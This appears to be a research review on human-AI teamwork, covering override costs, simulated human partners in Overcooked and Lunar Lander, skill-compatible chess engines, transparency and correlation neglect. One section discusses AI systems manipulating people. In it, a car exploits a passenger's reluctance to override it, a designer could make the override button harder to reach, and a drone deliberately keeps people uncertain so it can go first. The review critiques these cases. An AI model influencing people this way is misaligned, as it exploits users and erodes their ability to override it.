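With the table, neither partner can act alone. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study pairs in which the collaborator proposes each action and the person either lets it go ahead or overrides it with another. Overriding costs the person some effort $c$. If $V(b)$ is the value of the person's own best plan given their belief state $b$, and $Q(b,a)$ is the value they see in the proposed action $a$, they override when

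$$V(b)-Q(b,a)>c$$

Suppose a person values their own plan at 10 and the proposal at 9.5. They let the proposal pass if $c$ is 1 and override it if $c$ is 0.2. The rule assumes the person is optimistic and expects the collaborator to agree with them from the next step onwards.

In the main example, someone who wants to eat healthily asks an autonomous car to drive them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1/(1+\gamma t)$, which makes nearby rewards disproportionately attractive. With $\gamma=1$, a doughnut worth 5 that is five steps away is worth 0.83 to them now, and a vegan meal worth 10 that is eight steps away is worth 1.11. Four steps later, the doughnut is worth 2.5 and the meal 2, so the person takes the wheel to get the doughnut and regrets it afterwards. The car can suggest a detour that adds two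 steps but avoids the shop. The person may decide that saving two steps is not worth the effort of overriding the car.

In simulation, the collaborator had to learn both $c$ and $\gamma$ from the person's overrides. When $c$ was 0.2 or less, an impatient person always overrode it and ended up with the doughnut. Between 0.21 and 0.4, the collaborator tried the direct route past the shop, the person overrode it, and it switched to the detour. Above 0.4, the person let it take the direct route. In another task, by contrast, the collaborator had a wrong model of the task and learned from a better-informed person's overrides to act almost as well as they did. Çelikok and colleagues did not test any of this with people.

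Another difficulty arises when neither partner can see the whole situation. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. Its sensor works well from a distance, and the collaborator knows this, but the person thinks that distant readings are almost useless, so the two draw different conclusions from the same readings. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time and the person believes it is right 55% of the time. If both start at even odds, one "good" reading makes the collaborator 95% sure that the rock is good but the person only 55% sure, so the person may refuse to let the rover pick it up. It would take 15 "good" readings in a row to make the person 95% sure, and in that time the rover could have driven to the rock and inspected it up close.

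Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. They prove a bound on the gap $D$ between the two belief states, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $D'$ is the gap after the next observation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D']\;\le\;(1-m)\,D+3v\sqrt{\varepsilon}-\left(\frac{vD}{\sqrt{2}\,\log(1/\mu)}\right)^{2}$$

The number $m$ measures how quickly random changes in the world make old disagreements irrelevant, and $v$ measures how informative the observations are. The person's error about the sensor is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\mu$ is the smallest probability that either partner gives to any state. Rocks do not change, so $m=0$ for the rover, and the collaborator can reduce the disagreement only by taking more measurements. The bound then guarantees progress only if the last term is larger than the middle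 one, which requires a large disagreement or a small error about the sensor. Telling the person how reliable the sensor is might be quicker, if they believe it.

### The manipulation objection

The passenger goes along with the detour because objecting seems slightly too much trouble. A critic could call this manipulation, since the car exploits the passenger's reluctance to intervene and gives them no reason to agree.

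*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes manipulation by robots as influencing users without regard to their interests, or even against them. It says manipulation is not always unethical, and attributes intentional manipulation to designers who reward a robot for compliance or engagement. The car's influence is easier to defend because it serves an aim that the passenger gave it. But the passenger also wants a doughnut when they reach the shop, and the designer has decided that the earlier wish matters more.

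Çelikok and colleagues reply that their collaborator cannot forbid anything, since the person may ignore it and override every action. They add that the effort of overriding reflects the person's own reasons for delegating. They contrast this with proposals in behavioural economics that remove tempting options altogether. Their reply is a better defence against the charge of coercion than against the charge of manipulation. In their simulations, the collaborator could change an impatient person's behaviour only when overriding took enough effort to deter them. A designer could increase the collaborator's influence by making the override button harder to reach, without removing any options.

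The table robot also limits its influence by giving way to people who insist. Nikolaidis and colleagues justify this by arguing that the robot must keep people's trust for the team to work well. However, the robot never told anyone why it was trying to face the door, and some of those who followed it made up reasons, such as that it could not move backwards. An explanation would have treated them with more respect, although many people in the 2017 study of robots that speak doubted the explanations they heard.

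Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots influence people whether or not anyone intends it, so designers should model the long-term effects. For example, a self-driving car that keeps cutting in could make other drivers more aggressive. That is a good reason to predict influence, but their method also maximises it for the robot's benefit. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone programmed to try to go first. Its reward included a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its aim, so it switched at random between bold and cautious flying. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing away than a predictable drone (p < 0.001). The person and the drone had separate tasks, and the drone gained time by making the person wait.

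One test for telling these cases apart is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. Yu and colleagues' collaborator passes easily, because it works better when people can tell what its goal is. The table robot would probably pass too, since it has a good reason for facing the door. The car might pass with a passenger who had asked for help in resisting temptation. The drone fails, because someone who knew that it would always back away in the end could keep walking.

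*Responsible Personalisation* warns that the risk is greatest in long relationships, where small influences add up. For example, according to the review of adaptive collaboration, people who repeatedly receive AI advice may lose the knowledge that made them useful to the team. The studies of steering are too short to detect such effects. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' study, for example, participants moved the table only twice with the adaptive robot.

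## Training AI partners with simulated people who make human errors

Experiments with people have to be short, but a collaborator that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than any person could give it. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained an *Overcooked* player for 30 million steps of the game, which would take a person making five moves a second nearly ten weeks of nonstop play. Designers therefore let the collaborator practise with simulated partners, and the choice of partners determines which human habits and mistakes it learns to handle.

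### Why self-play fails with people

The easiest training partner to obtain for an AI collaborator is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but in cooperative games the copies tend to develop conventions that nobody else knows. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players exchange hints about their cards. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

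Suppose two cooks can walk round a ring-shaped kitchen in either direction. They deliver ten soups if they both go the same way, but only two if they keep colliding. An AI trained with copies of itself that always go clockwise delivers ten soups with a copy every time. If half of all people go anticlockwise, it averages only six with a stranger, because it never met a partner going the other way in training and so never learned to handle collisions.

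Carroll and colleagues trained a collaborator with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, divided each set in half and trained one network on each half to copy the players. One cloned player became the collaborator's training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. In most kitchens, a collaborator that practised only with a cloned player never learned to play well and let its partner do the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore started it on self-play and gradually switched it to the cloned player.

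In simulation, the self-play agents did very well when paired with their own copies, but when paired with the human stand-in they struggled to match even a simple clone of human play. The same was true of agents from *population-based training*, in which three agents practised together and altered copies of the best one replaced the worst. The collaborator that had practised with a cloned player did better with the stand-in than both of these types of agent.

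Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played all five kitchens with one of the three collaborators. The collaborator trained with a cloned player did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two collaborators in the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, in many of which people had obstructed the AI, apparently to see how it would react. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06).

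The self-play agents often relied on one direction of travel in Coordination Ring and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. People gradually learned to work around these habits, which the cloned players could not do. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller with people than in simulation.

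The cloned players were also more erratic than a self-play agent, so practising with them may have helped by exposing the collaborator to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had failed too, but its population of three agents offered little variety. The question matters to designers because variety is easy to produce, whereas a realistic human model usually requires recordings of people.

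### Varied partners without human data

Strouse and colleagues introduced *fictitious co-play* in 2021. The method trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of them during training. The early copies can barely play and the late ones are experts, so *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes the method as simulating a population with varied skill levels. The collaborator then practises with all the copies. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, credit this method with robust coordination with people in *Overcooked*, without any human data in training.

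However, all these partners are trained to earn the same rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why this is a problem, using the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the saved agents all make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup anyway, and a collaborator trained with those agents spoils it.

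The project page for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* describes *hidden-utility self-play*, which gives some training partners a private reward on top of the task's points. Suppose a soup is worth 20 points, and there is time for ten onion soups or six tomato soups. An ordinary partner makes onion soup, for 200 points instead of 120. A partner that privately loses 5 points for every onion it touches would get 5 points from each three-onion soup, or 50 in total, so it makes tomato soup. The AI being trained has to learn to recognise this preference from the partner's moves.

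Kang and colleagues vary the partners' routes. They pick one or more states of the game, such as a cook standing at a certain spot, and penalise the partner for coming close to them:

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here $R$ is the usual reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the partner reaches, and each $\tilde s$ is a blocked state. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A partner with a blocked state in the upper corridor learns to carry its onions along the lower one. Blocking the only place to get plates would make the partner useless, so the method estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually chooses the most damaging ones less often. The collaborator practises half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, without being told which states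 they avoid.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods by *cross-play*, which pairs each agent with another trained with the same method from a different random starting point. Each cell below gives the average score with the agent's own copy, then the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Half-trained partners | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
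| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Self-play agents lost 95% of their score in Forced Coordination when paired with a stranger. Agents that had practised with half-trained partners did about as well with strangers as with their own copies, but did not score very well with either. Practice with blocked states gave the highest cross-play score in all four kitchens. The difference was even larger in a game where four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could share out in 24 ways. Agents that had practised with half-trained partners had a cross-play score of 236, and those that had practised with blocked states scored 957, although both scored over 980 with their own copies.

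In a study with 40 people, the collaborator trained with blocked states scored highest in all five kitchens. It also collided with people least often, and participants rated it the smoothest to work with. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the published versions of its rivals, which may have favoured theirs. The result still suggests that training partners can be useful without making human mistakes, since these partners avoided corridors because of hidden penalties, which people don't do. Partners that take different routes may be enough in a game where the main difficulty is agreeing who goes where, but they give a collaborator no practice with someone who reacts late or misses a change.

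### Partners with human reactions and perception

Simmons and colleagues built those limits into their simulated partners. They used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, and divided the controls so that neither partner could land alone. The collaborator fires the main engine, which slows the descent, and its partner fires the side thrusters, which tilt and steer the craft.

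Each simulated partner has its own typical delays, chosen from ranges based on research into human reaction times:

| Limit | Typical length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Processing delay | 80–110 ms | The partner sees the craft as it was a moment ago |
| Motor delay | 60–80 ms | The thruster responds late |
| Recovery time | 120–150 ms | The partner cannot act again immediately |
| Shortest press | 80 ms | The partner cannot tap a key any faster |

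The delays also vary from one action to the next. Most are close to the partner's typical delay, but a few are much longer, as happens when a person's attention lapses.

The partners also miss small changes. By *Weber's law*, the smallest change a person can detect is a fixed proportion of the original quantity. A partner that last registered a speed $v$ along one axis notices a new speed only when it differs by at least

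$$\max(0.02,\;w\,|v|)$$

where $w$ lies between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the partner. If $w=0.09$ and the partner last registered a falling speed of 1, it continues to act on that value until the speed drops to 0.91 or rises to 1.09. In the meantime, it has a slightly false belief about how fast the craft is falling. Changes in tilt have a similar threshold. A partner with average eyesight notices a change of about 0.9 degrees when the craft is upright but needs about 5 degrees when it is leaning by 23, because people judge angles best near the vertical.

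Simmons and colleagues first trained each partner to fly the craft alone under these limits. They rewarded it for the same things as a human player and did not tell it to play like a person. Under computational rationality, humanlike play should emerge from training if the limits are realistic.

To test this, they asked 20 people who were new to the game to fly ten missions each, and had 45 constrained agents and 45 unconstrained ones fly the same missions. They described each player by 22 features, such as how long they held down a key, and measured the *energy distance* between groups:

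$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are random players from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random players from the other. The formula subtracts the differences within each group from the typical difference between the groups, so two identical groups have a distance of zero.

The average distance between the constrained agents and the human players was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Simmons and colleagues also repeatedly split the human players into two random halves. The distance between the halves averaged 1.19, with 95% of the distances between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits made the agents more humanlike, but they were still easy to tell from people. This benchmark is rough because each half had only ten people.

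The limits made the agents hold a side thruster for about as long as people did, an average of 280 ms compared with 299 for people and 47 for unconstrained agents. They did not make the agents correct a tilt as slowly as people, who took 286 ms, while constrained agents took 131 and unconstrained agents 146. This may be because the constrained agents still received the craft's exact turning rate, from which they could work out a tilt they were not supposed to see. The human players also differed much more in skill. Their scores had a standard deviation of 211, compared with 50 for the constrained agents, so a collaborator trained with these agents would get little practice with partners as weak as the weakest human players.

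Simmons and colleagues then compared collaborators trained with four kinds of partner. Some practised with 45 constrained partners, some with 45 half-trained partners, and some with 45 fully trained partners, while others learned alongside a single partner. After training, every collaborator flew with new partners of all four kinds.

| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
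|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203 | 267 |
| Fully trained population | 278 | 243 |
| Half-trained | 280 | 233 |
| One partner, learning together | 243 | 223 |

Only the collaborators that had practised with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar kinds. Simmons and colleagues present this as the clearest result, but they also acknowledge that constrained partners were the hardest for everyone to fly with. These partners are counted in the last column for the other collaborators, but in the middle column for those trained with them. Leaving constrained partners out of the last column shrinks the drop for the fully trained population from 35 points to about 10, and the drop for half-trained partners from 48 to about 23.

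A fairer comparison uses only the kinds of partner that neither collaborator trained with. On that measure, training with constrained partners was no better or worse than the best existing methods, which train with the fully trained population (a difference of −4.5 points) or with half-trained partners (+4.0). It was better than learning alongside one partner (+27.5). Whether the added realism helps with human partners is still unknown, because Simmons and colleagues had planned a study with 100 participants but had not run it when they published these results.

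### Chess moves that a weaker partner can follow

A collaborator can also avoid situations in which its partner is likely to make mistakes. Chess commentators talk about "engine moves" that only a computer would play, and human players who copy one often don't know how to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs whose moves a weaker partner can follow up.

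In a tag-team version of chess, a strong and a weak program share one side, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them plays it. The weak program is Maia, which imitates human players at a chosen level, here roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Suppose one move gives the team a 60% chance of winning if the strong program makes the next move but 40% if the weak one does, while another gives 56% and 52%. A conventional engine would choose the first move, but the second is better when averaged over the coin toss, at 54% compared with 50%.

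One of Hamade and colleagues' programs considers who might play the next two moves, uses models of the other players to predict what they would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Its team scored 66% (with a win worth one point and a draw half) against a team that paired Leela, a superhuman engine, with the same kind of weak partner. In ordinary chess, without partners, the program scored only 14% against Leela.

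Its own moves lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. Some of the advantage came from positions that confused the weak player on the other team, which would not help in a purely cooperative task.

Two other programs beat Leela's team. One explores possible continuations using only Maia's predictions, and the other is a version of Leela retrained on tag-team games. In *hand and brain*, where the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move, the program based on Maia's predictions did best, with 60%. No people took part in these games. Maia learned from human games, but the most successful tag-team program had an exact model of its partner, which a program working with a person would not have.

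### Matching the AI's pace to people

People are also much slower than game-playing agents. Carroll and colleagues noticed that one of their planning programs did badly with the human stand-in largely because it planned for perfectly efficient movement. A designer can train the collaborator with slower partners, as Simmons and colleagues did, or slow the collaborator itself.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, isolated the effect of pace by varying how quickly an *Overcooked* agent acted while keeping its policy the same. The agent, trained by self-play, acted on every frame of the game with 91 people. With another 85, it waited between actions for as long as human players typically do. The researchers compared these teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of AI agents.

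Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the AI's pace to the human's did not improve the team's overall performance. They divided the number of soups the mixed teams delivered by the number from the better of the all-human and all-AI teams. This ratio rose from 0.13 at full speed to 0.75 at human speed, but it can rise without the mixed teams delivering more soups, because the all-AI teams slowed down too. Suppose human pairs deliver 10 soups, fast AI pairs 60 and mixed teams 8, for a ratio of 0.13. If slow AI pairs deliver 10 and mixed teams 7.5, the ratio rises to 0.75 even though the mixed teams deliver slightly fewer.

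Slowing the agent down did change how the partners shared the work. With the fast agent, people did more than the AI at every stage of cooking. With the slow one, the AI mostly put onions in the pot while people did more of the plating and delivery. Human-AI teams still delivered fewer soups than pairs of people (p = 0.04), so a suitable pace does not make up for a policy trained only with copies of itself. The agent had also never trained with a partner slower than itself. Training at several speeds might therefore achieve more than slowing the agent down afterwards, and Roessling and colleagues suggest trying this next.

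Differences in speed can also distort comparisons between training methods, because a fast agent can score well by doing most of the work itself. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), the TALENTS paper, avoids this by limiting every agent to human speed.

### New partners in new kitchens

A household robot has to work with strangers in homes it has never seen, but researchers usually test a collaborator in the same kitchen it trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and kitchens during training. They trained self-play agents in thousands of computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each agent. A collaborator then practised with these copies in varied kitchens. It also had to predict the next state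 of the game, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do.

The first test of the method was a simple game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, an agent that had trained in varied environments but only with itself scored about half as much as the collaborator trained with the new method. In *Overcooked*, 73 people each played one of two kitchens with six collaborators. The new collaborator scored significantly higher than the other five. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in both.

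Zhang and colleagues found that the collaborator had learned something about its partner's skill. They could tell from its internal activity, better than chance, whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and their estimates became more accurate as the game went on. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players it classed as most skilled had reported the most experience with the game, though the relationship was weak.

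The collaborator also used this information. In one situation, it holds an onion beside a pot containing one onion, while a pot further away contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to fill the further pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The collaborator formed a crude human model on its own by practising with partners of different abilities.

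Zhang and colleagues' partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, about the same as half-trained partners (0.31) and less than a population designed for diversity (0.43). The collaborator trained with them still did better than those trained with either of the other groups. The varied kitchens and the prediction task may explain some of this advantage, so the study does not isolate the effect of the partners.

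In all these kitchens, the collaborator could always see its partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, limited its view, so the partner was often out of sight. Their collaborator learns to estimate where the partner is and what they tend to do. During training, the target for the location estimate is based partly on the rule that a partner last seen five steps ago can be at most five squares from that spot. With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, this collaborator averaged 249 points in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best alternative. The difference was negligible (25 compared with 24) where neither cook could finish a dish alone.

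### Do simulated scores predict scores with people?

Tests with simulated partners are fast and repeatable, but they can favour one method over another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that researchers often generate test partners in the same way as training partners, so the test resembles the training. Clones of human players avoid this, but they imitate people imperfectly and require recordings. Average scores can also mislead, because the highest possible score depends on the partner. If a collaborator scores 36 out of a possible 40 with a clumsy partner and 120 out of a possible 200 with a skilled one, the first result is better even though the score is lower.

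Wang and colleagues build test partners with many different private rewards and select those that call for different responses from the collaborator. They compare the collaborator's score with each partner to the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner. In *Overcooked*, they found that their results were consistent with those from human players.

Cross-play has some support as a measure of how well AI agents work with each other. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether it depends on programming details that might vary between teams. They trained agents with 22 versions of one method in a cooperative game called Yokai, then dropped the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. In the remaining 11, pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, so agents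 from one version gave a fair picture of the method. But all the agents learned by the same basic method, so the results are little evidence of how they would work with people.

Simulation has sometimes correctly predicted which AI partner would do best with people. The partners built by Carroll and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each did best with both simulated people and real players. These results are encouraging, but researchers may be less likely to publish a new method that succeeds in simulation and then fails with people. Simulation has also made wrong predictions. For example, Seow and colleagues' predicting partner did better than its rival in simulation but no better with 194 people.

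Simmons and colleagues plan to test cross-play directly by checking whether the four kinds of collaborator rank in the same order with people as in simulation. Agreement on the winner alone would be weak evidence, because there is a one in four chance of picking it by luck. The simulated scores also support few clear predictions. Averaged over all the partners, they were 252 for the fully trained population, 251 for constrained partners, 244 for half-trained partners and 228 for learning alongside one partner. If people did best with the third-placed collaborator, that would hardly count against cross-play, because the top three were nearly tied. A study would test cross-play more severely if it included collaborators with very different simulated scores, such as the self-play and blocked-state agents that scored 41 and 316 with strangers in Coordination Ring.

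## Choosing what feedback to give, when and in what form

Even a collaborator that adapts well to people sometimes has to tell its teammate something. A robot that has salted the pasta water could say so, explain why it did, or predict how salting it again would affect the meal. If the robot decides that speaking is worth the interruption, it must still choose the message that would help most, which depends on what the teammate already knows and what they have to decide.

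### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an AI system can show about itself into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

| Level | What the display shows | In the pasta task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's current state, goals and proposed actions | "I'm about to salt the water" |
| 2 | Its reasons and constraints | "The pasta can't go in until I do" |
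| 3 | Expected results and their uncertainty | "We should be able to eat in about 15 minutes" |

Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can predict how a situation will develop without knowing its current state, but a message can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result to decide whether to step in. Each extra item also takes time and attention to read.

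For Chen and colleagues, the aim of transparency is to help people accept a robot's good suggestions and override its bad ones. They do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a display reveals that the robot is often wrong, people should rely on the robot less.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on four displays in turn. The first display covered level 1, the second added the main reason for the robot's actions, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. The experimenters asked SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

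The second and third displays both gave the robot's reason, but people understood its reasoning better with the third, so the predictions may have helped them make sense of it. They were also better at predicting what the robot would do. The effect on understanding was modest: the choice of display explained about 6% of the variation. Participants trusted the robot most with the third display and reported no extra workload. Adding the uncertainty brought no further benefit.

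In another experiment covered by the same review, Helldin and colleagues showed operators how accurate and certain a system's sensors were. The operators identified targets more accurately but took longer to decide and had a higher workload. When a car is about to crash, the gain in accuracy may not be worth the slower decision. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, but they helped develop the three levels themselves.

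### Explaining only what differs

The three levels classify information but do not identify which facts a particular teammate is missing. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes explaining a robot's plan by correcting the person's model of the task where it differs from the robot's. Favier and colleagues' planner corrects a teammate's beliefs about facts when those beliefs would lead to a wrong action. Model reconciliation can also correct beliefs about what actions require and do, and its purpose is to make the robot's own plan look sensible to the person.

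Let $\pi^*$ be the robot's best plan, $M^H$ the person's model of the task, and $C(\pi,M)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, such as its number of steps. The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections $E$ that makes its plan as cheap as any other in the corrected model:

$$C(\pi^*,\,M^H+E)=\min_{\pi}\,C(\pi,\,M^H+E)$$

Chakraborti and colleagues' example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block across a room. It could topple over if it drove with its arm out and its torso raised. It therefore picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The person expects only three steps and sees no reason for the tuck. They are missing three facts:

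- Fetch must tuck in its arm before driving.
- Fetch must lower its torso before driving.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact is enough to make the four-step plan the shortest one the person can think of, so the robot can leave out the other two. But this explanation could fail later if the person found out that the torso has to be low without learning that tucking lowers it. They would then expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. An explanation made up of the second and third facts would hold whatever the person later learned about the remaining difference. The shorter explanation may be better for a visitor, and the longer one for someone who will work with Fetch every day.

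Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems, deleting rules at random to create the person's model. When ten rules were missing, a block-stacking plan needed two or three corrections and a rover's plan one or two. In a delivery task with five missing rules, the robot had to explain at least four. The search also slows down quickly as the differences between the models increase. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

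No people took part, and the method assumes the robot knows the person's model exactly. Later research relaxes this assumption. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating the person's model from past interactions, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method by Sreedharan that finds explanations to suit a whole set of possible models.

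Another assumption is that the person can plan as well as the robot. A teammate who plans only one step ahead may know every rule and still not see why the arm has to go in now. That teammate needs to hear the consequence ("I'd fall over"), which is closer to Chen and colleagues' third level than to a missing rule. The wording also matters because, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several smallest explanations, and people value them differently even when they are logically equivalent.

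### Showing the situation as well as the advice

Someone who has to approve an AI's recommendation can also check it against the situation, if they can see the situation. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to imagine commanding a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten rounds, participants studied six charts of a probe's proposed flight path, made a first decision about whether it should attempt a landing, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

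The experimenters varied what people knew beforehand. One group saw only the charts. Another also saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third group saw this context and had to answer a question about each part of it.

In the first experiment, 90 people worked with an AI that was always right. Before learning its recommendation, those who had seen the context made the same decision as the AI more often (p = 0.0001), so they were making better decisions on their own. After people saw the recommendation, agreement rose to about 90% in every group. Because the AI was always right, people who knew little about the situation could do as well as those who knew more by following its advice.

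In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time. The more context people had, the less often they followed its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), with agreement falling towards 40%. Someone who always followed this AI would get six landings in ten right, compared with 8.4 for someone who followed all its good advice but only 40% of its bad advice. Context had no significant effect on agreement over all ten rounds (p = 0.08), but that measure is uninformative because good context should increase agreement when the AI is right and reduce it when the AI is wrong.

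People with more context found the task more demanding. Having to rate each flight chart as good, bad or uncertain also tended to make the task harder but did not significantly improve decisions, so the benefit of more context did not come from extra work alone.

The experiment was favourable to context because the AI failed only in particular weather conditions, and the context screens showed the weather. A real system may fail for reasons that no display shows. The participants were also beginners and had no time limit. Srivastava and colleagues could not directly compare awareness between people who had seen the context and people who had not.

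### Advice based on evidence the person already has

Srivastava and colleagues chose the context to match the information the AI was supposed to use. That lets people check the AI's advice, but it also makes their agreement with the AI less informative. Suppose a cook is 80% sure that a fish has gone off, which is odds of 4 to 1. The collaborator examines the same signs and reaches the same conclusion. If the cook treats this as an independent second opinion, their odds rise to 16 to 1 and they become 94% sure, although neither has learned anything new. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

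Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse how it affects decisions with two possible answers. In their model, the person and the AI each have a number of equally informative clues, and $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let $\ell_H$ be the logarithm of the odds that the person's clues give to the first answer and $\ell_A$ the same for the AI's clues. A person who completely ignores the overlap chooses the first answer when

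$$\ell_H+w\,\ell_A>0$$

where $w$ is their trust in the AI, with 1 meaning that they give its evidence full weight. The complete model also covers people who partly allow for the overlap.

Now suppose the cook judges the fish by nine signs and is right 80% of the time. With $w=1$, the formula gives these results:

| What the AI uses | AI alone | Cook with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One of the same nine signs | 61% | 79.1% |
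| Three of the same nine signs | 69% | 78.6% |
| All nine signs | 80% | 80.0% |
| Three signs the cook has missed | 69% | 83.4% |

When the AI uses three of the cook's signs, those three count twice and outweigh some of the others. The cook then does only as well as someone with eight signs, so improving the AI from one shared sign to three makes the cook's choices worse. Improving it from three to nine removes the harm, because every sign then counts twice and their relative weights stay the same as before. The cook becomes too confident but makes the same choices.

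In general, if $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the amounts of evidence that the person and the AI have, a person who ignores the overlap does worse with the AI than alone when

$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H}<\frac{w+2\lambda-2}{w}$$

At full trust and 90% overlap, the AI does harm when it has less than 80% as much evidence as the person. Lower trust gives some protection. At $w=0.5$, the AI can do harm only if the overlap is above 75%, compared with 50% at full trust.

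When MIT publicised this research in November 2026, it made two claims that the formula does not support as general rules. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a team with a lot of overlap and neglect will do worse than either partner alone, and a more capable AI makes matters worse. Under the formula, the team always does at least as well as the weaker partner, and a more capable AI does more harm only up to a point. At full trust, the loss in accuracy is never more than about 1.4 percentage points, so the cook with three shared signs is already close to the worst case. Someone who gives the AI more weight than it deserves can lose more.

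Kong and colleagues did not observe the harm in their data. People answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. Across 2,199 pairs of first and final answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. People gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the AI could do harm only if the overlap was above 86%. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Their highest estimate for any subject was about 20%, in mathematics. They also found that people took at least some account of the overlap.

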